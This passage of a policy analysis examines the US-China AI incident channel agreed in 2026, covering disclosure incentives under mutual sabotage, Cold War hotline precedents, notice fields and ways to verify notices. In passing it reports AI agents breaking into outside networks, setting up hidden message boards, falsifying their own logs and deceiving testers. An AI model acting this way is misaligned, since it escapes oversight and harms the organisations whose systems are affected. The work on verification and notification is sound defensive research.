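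Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that states may be tempted to act before they lose the chance, and recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They argue that clear warnings, inspections and less violent options would let states stop a project without a war. They also see the standoff as temporary, and think that states that want the benefits of better AI would have reason to accept checks while it lasts. This is plausible if both sides mainly fear an accident. If one side believes that coming second means permanent defeat, sabotage only delays its rival, and it will face the same decision a few months later against a more hostile opponent.

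China and the United States are also in different positions. The most advanced projects are American, so by the paper's logic China has more reason to threaten sabotage now. The paper predicts that Beijing would not sit and wait if Washington launched a government project to build superintelligence. But Zhou's complaint about "one-way transparency" suggests that some Chinese experts believe American hackers can see into China's networks much better than Chinese defenders can. To them, a policy of mutual sabotage could look like a threat that only the United States can carry out. Other countries would have little influence over either side's decision but would share the consequences.

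Mazarr and Mueller, who assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), Mueller and David Frelinger want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable and to prepare defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic about one. Their plan removes some of the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, so a government would find it hard to pursue both fully.

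### What the threat does to disclosure

Under MAIM, a state may sabotage a rival's project because the developer is losing control of it. Admitting a serious safety failure therefore gives rivals evidence to justify an attack. But staying silent is also risky, because a rival that discovers the failure may conclude that it was more serious than it was, or that it was deliberate.

A government's choice to disclose or hide a safety failure depends heavily on how likely a rival is to discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting a loss of control carries a 10 percent chance of sabotage, and that a rival that discovers a hidden one will respond with sabotage 30 percent of the time. If the damage would be the same either way, silence is safer as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. A model that deceives its testers inside a company leaves nothing for foreigners to find,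 so a government has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. If agents have spread through foreign networks, the victims will probably notice, and the government does better to disclose the failure first.

A government also has more reason to stay silent when the report would reveal an unreleased system far more capable than its rival expected. The rival would then learn that the project is both dangerous and close to success, and under MAIM each is a reason to act. A lack of agreed red lines encourages silence too, because the government cannot know whether the rival will consider the failure serious enough for sabotage. Heavy state investment in the developer also discourages disclosure. Even without a foreign saboteur to fear, the European officials found it hard to turn on a company their government had backed.

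Disclosing a failure becomes more attractive when the rival might otherwise suspect an attack. In the first round of Robot Insurgency, if China had promptly and convincingly admitted that one of its AI systems had escaped, the players could have stopped preparing for war and asked for help. The admission would have been dangerous for China, but much less so than being taken for the attacker. Disclosure is also more attractive if the developer has already stopped the system, because the rival would then gain little from sabotage.

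A state could make a rival more likely to disclose a failure by promising not to treat it as grounds for sabotage if the rival reported it promptly and contained it. The European Commission gives companies a milder assurance that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A rival would find the promise hard to believe, especially from a government that feared permanent defeat. Inspections of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would also encourage disclosure by making failures harder to hide.

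For now, these are mainly concerns for governments. A company is more likely to worry about its reputation, including the effect of hostile propaganda. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* explored such propaganda in seven games, using a scenario in which China exploited Americans' fears about AI safety and jobs before escalating to attacks on AI facilities. Players thought the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI firms. That gives companies a reason to avoid bad publicity, but concealing a failure would probably deepen the distrust if the failure later came out.

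A government willing to admit a failure would still struggle to prove that the danger was over. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, expects a deadly accident to bring Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. The incident channel between the two governments could deliver the first warning quickly, but the receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

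## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident, who would answer or how soon a warning would be due.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting produced no joint measures. A few weeks later, Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* for a direct line for AI emergencies. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute this principle, but agreeing on it took a lot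 of diplomacy because Beijing often suspects Washington of using proposals about risk to hold China back.

Official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks while incidents multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

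According to the South China Morning Post (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this the following week. Asia Times (2026) reported that many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

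On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the alert system. He told CNBC afterwards that he wanted both sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs were free to slow down at any time. An American official who publicly blames a company can more easily report its failures to a rival, because the report need not embarrass the government.

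*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the New York talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Five days later the leaders ended their Washington summit by agreeing to create the channel.

### One agreement under two names

The White House published its account late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own on Saturday. The two accounts are similar in everything except what they call the technology.

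| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers the new name because, as he told reporters, "artificial means it's fake". He also wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese ministry did not confirm that, but said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry continued to use "AI" in its own documents.

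The difference in names may turn out to be harmless. Bessent and Trump use "superintelligence" for today's models, and nobody in Washington seems to intend a narrower meaning. Outside the Trump administration, though, the term usually means something far beyond today's AI, so a literal reader could conclude that an "SI incident" has never happened. An official could use that reading to avoid sending an embarrassing notice, which is a good reason to define "incident" without relying on either name.

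The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By contrast, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three directions for the talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, one of which was to let more countries be heard on AI governance. A narrow arrangement for sending warnings would not force either side to give way on this.

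### What the agreement leaves open

At least five questions remain.

- **Which incidents count?** Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.
- **Who answers?** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about staffing. Bessent and He lead the talks, and both deal mainly with trade and finance.
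- **What is the deadline?** Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings but has given no number of hours or days.
- **What must a notice contain?** It could be a bare statement that something has happened, or it could name the model, the affected systems and the steps taken to stop it.
- **What happens next?** The receiving government might have to acknowledge the notice, offer help or keep it confidential. Nor is there any published penalty for failing to send one.

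Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gaps. A person connected with them told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specific problems in November. The account then listed questions to settle, including which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to provide, and what to do if a government does not comply.

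Bessent later said, according to EconoTimes, that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving *its* models. It is clear who should give the warning when an American company tests its own model on its own servers, but less clear when someone else runs the model. If an American startup runs Kimi K3, the model is Chinese but only the Americans know what it did. If a criminal in a third country downloads Chinese weights, neither government may know about an incident.

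### Shenzhen, and a meeting with no announced result

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制*.

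Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the second and final day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The details of the channel were due for discussion that day, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). Public accounts of the meeting do not report that the leaders settled any of those details.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on November 21, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had set the full dialogue round for November 27 and were preparing it through their trade consultations. On November 24, a Caixin commentary by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as upcoming and suggested that it move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the round took place or produced anything. The officials may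 have met quietly or postponed the meeting. If they postponed it, they missed the one date that both September texts contained.

The best-known result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firmly established. Both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing, whereas VOA notes that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the new one. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the account did not mention military decisions.

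Bessent did not say what makes a military action "major", and neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions people must make. A military whose commanders approved everything the machine proposed would still comply with the understanding as Bessent described it.

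In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous". He said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defense was for American labs to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Criminals do use Chinese models, but not all AI-based attacks come from them. American models carried out the known break-ins into real organizations in 2026, and two months before the interview Bessent had held OpenAI responsible for the best-known one. He insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. But a Chinese official deciding whether to report a runaway Chinese model to Washington would have reason to expect American officials to cite the report in interviews like this one.

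### The hotline and the incidents-at-sea agreement

People often compare the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, but two other agreements between Washington and Moscow dealt more directly with accidents.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June and opened it in August 1963. It connected teletype machines, which print text sent from a distance, so that each side had an exact written message and no leader had to improvise on the telephone. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Operators sent test messages every hour.

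The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. The US Navy sent aircraft toward the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. A government whose AI agents had escaped into a rival's networks would want to send the same kind of message.

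The 1963 arrangement did not require either side to use the link. A 1971 agreement created that duty for nuclear accidents. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. The agreement specified which incidents counted, how soon notice was due and what the responsible side had to do, all of which the AI channel leaves open.

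The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement dealt with smaller and much more frequent incidents. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years and sometimes collided. The agreement required crews to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. Each side had to announce, usually three to five days ahead, any exercise that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement didn't limit the size or weapons of either navy, so neither had to give up an advantage to join. Naval attachés at the embassies passed on information about incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. Collisions and dangerous maneuvers became rarer.

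The annual meeting is probably the most useful part to copy. Officers who had argued about a near-collision at a meeting in Moscow knew whom to ask about the next one. Unlike the hotline, which let leaders talk in an emergency, the naval agreement gave specialists practice in discussing minor failures before any of them became an emergency.

### China's record with direct lines

Washington and Beijing already have two publicly known crisis lines, according to Ruhl. They set up one between the capitals in 1998 and added a military telephone link in 2008. China has not always answered. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok write. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from his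 American counterpart. His ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

After the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it wanted to explain the mistake, but Chinese leaders had reasons to show their anger first. The same could happen with the AI channel if American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems. Washington would want to say immediately that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but a Chinese official might not want to be the one to answer the call. A written message has an advantage because the other side can read it without agreeing to talk.

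Beijing has also suspended regular safety talks to express displeasure about an unrelated matter. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China stopped the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

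Military communication between the US and China is now working well. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces held a crisis communication meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3 and maritime safety talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. In September, the two countries' leaders had agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

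This record suggests that the AI channel would work best when relations are good and would be most at risk when the two governments needed it most. Its link to the trade talks adds to that risk, because the current trade truce lasts only until January. A line between technical staff, with a regular schedule and little political visibility, might be harder to cut off than one between ministers. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. These conditions are not always enough, since the maritime talks stopped for 20 months after Pelosi's visit, though they later resumed in the same form.

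### What should trigger a notice

Three analysts suggested thresholds to VOA. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She wanted both leaders to be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

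The threshold could also be set on a graded scale. The Institute for Security and Technology already has a five-level scale for loss of control. A threshold at Level 2 would have covered the incidents of summer 2026, while one at Level 3 would have excluded them all. The institute's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and China need to make a habit of talking.

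The table applies the three analysts' suggestions to the main cases of 2026 and treats both of Sisson's categories as grounds for a notice. None of the analysts proposed a deadline, so the dates use the 72-hour limit in New York's new law, counted from the day the developer identified the incident.

| Incident | Triolo | Chan | Sisson | Notice due | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | July 23 | July 21 |
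| Anthropic models at three organizations | Only if a victim was in the US or China | No | Yes | July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | No | No | Yes | June 25, if OpenAI knew by June 22 | September 4 |
| OpenAI agent in the Australian portal | No | No | Yes | August 14 | September 23 |
| Kimi K3 in Frontier's sandbox | No | No | Arguably | Unclear | August 5 to 7 |

Under Chan's test, neither country would have used the channel all year. That may be appropriate for a line to the two leaders, but nobody would have practiced using it before the first disaster.

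Triolo's test covers the Hugging Face case but not the Australian and German cases, because the victims in those were in neither the US nor China. The wiki case might still count if writing on a page that anyone can edit is unauthorized access, since OpenAI's agents also left messages on a chemistry wiki set up by a teacher in Massachusetts. For Hugging Face, the notice would have been due two days after OpenAI's public announcement, so Beijing would have learned of the incident from the news before the deadline.

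Sisson's first category, unexpected behavior during research, is broad enough to include almost everything, and it could have produced a much earlier warning. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on June 27, so a notice would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the staff on call had decided that the test did not need to stop, so they would have been very unlikely to report it to a foreign power.

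In the Australian case, if OpenAI had told Washington on August 11 and Washington had told Beijing within three days, China would have learned about a weakness in an Australian government system 27 days before OpenAI told Australia. A channel between two powers therefore also needs a rule that victims in other countries are told first, or at least that notices leave out anything that would help someone repeat the intrusion.

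None of the tests fits Kimi K3 well, because it did not break into anything. Under Bessent's description, Beijing would have had to report the episode because the model is Chinese, although Moonshot may have learned of it from the press.

All four clear cases involved American developers, so most notices in 2026 would have gone from Washington to Beijing. Chinese companies may have had incidents that never became public, and Beijing would have had to report those under the same rule. American officials would need some confidence that Beijing was reporting them, or they would soon feel that only their side was disclosing incidents.

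The channel probably needs two thresholds. Technical staff could exchange notices under something like Triolo's test, and a much higher threshold, closer to Sisson's rule for critical infrastructure, could determine when to alert the leaders.

### Secrets, propaganda and companies

The dates in the table apply only if each developer tells its government immediately, which no general federal rule requires. Until both countries have the domestic reporting systems that Triolo considers necessary, the two governments can share only what companies volunteer or intelligence agencies discover. The agencies would be reluctant to share their discoveries, because a warning about an accident at a Chinese laboratory could reveal that American spies were watching it.

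Notices can also reveal a system's capabilities. Beijing would learn from a notice about an unreleased model that the model exists and roughly how capable it is. CBS News reported that Trump said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". Triolo thought that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

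A government that receives a notice may also be tempted to use it as propaganda. After Sverdlovsk, the American ambassador's private question reached the press within a day. China's Ministry of State Security wrote its article about the German wiki from newspaper reports alone, and a confidential notice would have given it better material sooner. The nuclear notification convention lets a state restrict the use of details it gives in confidence, but neither September text mentions such a right.

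Companies would discover most incidents, but they have no announced role in the channel. Lim and Kok called the private sector's absence a weakness, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that governments would use the mechanism effectively. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants officials to draw on companies' technical expertise while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI could have explained to a foreign government what its agents had been trying to do.

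Some American skeptics accept the channel but fear what it might lead to. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes signing any agreement that limits American developers. It notes that the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated, also started with talks. This is a fair warning about treaties that nobody can verify, but a duty to report accidents is a much smaller commitment and would leave every American company free to build what it likes.

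### The case for a thin channel

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he argued that China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chan likewise considered a grand bargain very unlikely but said Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times. A limited channel may therefore be possible even without a stronger agreement.

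A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The American officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced this problem and wanted a back channel set up beforehand. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. None of these measures requires either country to slow its AI development or share a model.

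Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to preserve the American lead in AI, but he thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the United States and China to race without discussing the risks. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense.

The line could also be useful when neither country is at fault. Ruhl imagines China learning that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might then have only minutes to act together. Both would have less reason to hesitate because neither would have to admit a failure of its own.

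A first exchange need not reveal secrets. Experts told VOA that sharing information about recent incidents and safety practices would show that the two governments were serious. American officials could bring OpenAI's published report on Hugging Face, and Chinese officials could bring Alibaba's account of the ROME agent that mined cryptocurrency. Discussing both would at least show whether the two sides mean the same thing by "incident".

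## What rival states could share and check

Before the United States and China can exchange useful warnings about AI incidents, they must decide what a warning should contain and how the receiver could check it. Rivals solved a similar problem during the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of AI safety research rivals could share without harming themselves.

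### Which safety work is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers of cooperation between rival states. It could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, or improve the rival's AI more than one's own. It could expose national secrets, for example when researchers estimate what AI hackers could do to a power grid. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

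| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see secret hardware, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state may bend the standard to favor its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build harmful systems | Harder |
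| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Methods that draw out a model's full ability can also improve the model | Harder |

Protocols rank well because they mostly record what both sides already know. The ranking is the researchers' judgment, and it doesn't account for how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The subject chosen within an area can matter as much as the area itself. For instance, a joint test for biased answers reveals far less than a joint test of hacking ability.

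Rival states could share standards for reporting incidents as well as protocols. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident and which details should go to whom. They would have little existing law to copy, since the European, Californian and New York rules define serious or critical incidents but not "incident" itself (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

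States reveal almost nothing by agreeing on a blank form, but filling it in after a real incident gives a rival new facts, so they have to weigh the four dangers again for each field.

### What a notice could contain

| Field | Value to the receiver | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | High: defenders know where to look | Little about the model, but it points attackers to victims who have not repaired their systems |
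| Time | High: defenders know which records to keep and search | How long the developer took to notice |
| Type of behavior | Moderate: it helps to tell an accident from an attack | Little, if both sides use broad categories |
| Whether it has stopped | High: it separates an emergency from a later review | Little about technology, though "no" could cause alarm |
| Model capability | Moderate: it suggests how strong defenses must be | A great deal, especially about an unreleased model |
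| Flaw used | High, if the receiver runs the same software | A method of attack, until somebody repairs the flaw |

The first four fields would make a useful first notice. They are similar to the 1986 nuclear convention's requirement that states report an accident's nature, time and location. In the Australian case, the time alone would have helped, because the intrusion went unnoticed for weeks and defenders may delete the relevant records before they know to search them.

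"Stopped" needs a careful definition. When Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on July 13, 2026, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, so a notice that the incident had stopped would have been true only of Hugging Face's network. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four steps that a notice could report separately: containing the system, regaining control of it, repairing the technical damage and repairing the damage to society.

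They also group incidents that share a cause, so that many small cases can count as one large one. When OpenAI's agents wrote on small sites, each owner saw a little vandalism. A notice listing the sites together would have described a large group of agents looking for places to communicate.

The sender can usually leave out the model's capability, although the other fields may reveal some of it. For example, "Entered an outside network without permission" covers both a single agent that found an unsecured way in and 700 agents that worked together. A longer description would tell the rival which it was. It is still worth reporting whether a copy of the model is running outside the developer's control, because then the danger continues after the developer shuts down its own computers.

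Details of the flaw should go first to whoever can fix it, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. If agents are still spreading and no fix exists, the notice can recommend switching off the affected service without explaining how to attack it.

Rival states can share near misses and lessons for defenders more slowly and in more detail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the field's most pressing tasks. It suggests that companies and governments copy the information-sharing centers of other high-risk industries.

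### Whether sharing helps the side that is behind

An American skeptic could object that even a careful notice helps China. The most capable models are American, so Beijing would learn more from American notices than Washington would from Chinese ones. A single notice might reveal little, but a year of them could show which companies were testing powerful agents and how often their monitoring failed.

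The country that is behind has its own reasons to refuse. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control needs. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China seems to want parity before it negotiates. Chinese officials also fear that AI safety will become another reason for blacklists and export controls, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

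The strongest argument for sharing is that some failures endanger both countries. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear explosion. An accident with a Soviet weapon could have started a war that killed Americans. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

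Both conditions matter for AI. If AI agents are spreading through software that both countries use, the danger is shared, and a government can describe where the agents are without describing how to build them. If a model has deceived its testers inside a laboratory, the danger to the other country is more remote and the most useful detail is how the model did it, so the skeptic's objection is much stronger in this second case.

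Larger agreements need stronger proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Sending a notice does not require such a limit, so each side can send one on weaker evidence about the other. It would still want to know that the notices it received were true.

### Checking a notice against records

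In 2015 China and the United States agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A notice of an AI safety failure that included the claim "nobody ordered this" would face the same problem, because that claim is also about intent.

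Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a checkable claim must specify four things in advance: the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. "The incident is over" does not meet this standard. A developer could instead state that "no agent from this test contacted an outside computer after 6 p.m. on July 13," which could meet it if somebody else recorded the traffic.

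Such a claim is also easier to disprove than to confirm. One reliable record of a later contact is enough to disprove it, but the receiver can confirm it only with records that would have caught every contact.

Victims' records are the most readily available check, and Hugging Face's records already contained a clue that pointed to OpenAI. But a victim can confirm only what happened on its own network, and it may not have noticed anything, as in some of Anthropic's break-ins.

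The developer's logs cover much more, but the developer controls them. One remedy is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls research on these methods "comparatively mature". However, few agent systems use them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

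A sealed log can also be false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an agent and logs its actions leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the software wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

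This weakness is greater when the agent can write to the log. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had practiced falsifying their own records, so a rival government would have little reason to trust a log that those agents could write to.

Alterations to a log are much easier to detect with a second record that neither the agent nor its software can alter. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the software and the model, then compared that record with the ordinary log. In one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The best AI reader given only the ordinary log noticed about half the alterations. The researchers made these alterations themselves, in their own sandbox. A developer could still falsify both records if it controlled them.

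Between rival states, somebody outside the developer's country would therefore have to hold part of the evidence. A developer could deposit a hash of each day's log with a neutral body. The hash would expose any later changes to the log without revealing its contents, but it would not expose an event that nobody had logged.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more ambitious second record. A device that both sides trust would record traffic at a data center's connection to the outside world for later checks. This could reveal an agent that broke into a foreign network, but not one that deceived its testers without sending traffic outside the data center. The proposal is so far only a schematic design.

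### Sending inspectors

Governments could start inspecting data centers now if they agreed to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labor-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgment that the strictest kind of AI audit, with short-notice visits and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet.

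A cheaper option is a video tour in which the auditor tells staff where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls this method "relatively established" for checking where chips are. A tour could help confirm that a particular group of computers was off, but it would not show what agents had done on them.

Nuclear inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement reveals whether an AI system will do harm. AI inspectors would have to rely more on logs, interviews and tests, all of which need the developer's cooperation. A developer can withhold a lot even from investigators it has invited from its own country, as OpenAI's limits on the METR and Redwood investigators show.

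Much of the research on verification is about making sure that nobody is secretly building AI that an agreement forbids, which is harder than checking a notice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They conclude that the search for hidden computers would be the first method to fail as violations came to require less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones.

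After an incident notice, the inspectors would at least know which site to visit. They could check that the reported system was off there, but they could not rule out a copy in a small data center elsewhere.

### Testing a model without handing it over

The receiver may also want to know whether the model would behave the same way again. If the model has open weights, as Kimi K3 does, the receiver can download them and test it. But developers of closed models do not want to give a rival the weights, and testers do not want developers to see the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass.

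*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed special hardware that would keep both secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

1. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, so that both sides can check what it will run.
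2. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden, and approves the test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The evaluators tested Gemini on private questions about dangerous subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute also took part, using its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

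The trial fell short of what two rival states would need. Google couldn't make all its code open to inspection in the time available, and the evaluators accepted this. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave. The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not conspire against the tester, and in this trial the provider and the chip makers were all American. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that assumption, as Washington would if the cloud and chips were Chinese. The whole model also ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but they found that legal agreements and code review already delayed them more than computing did.

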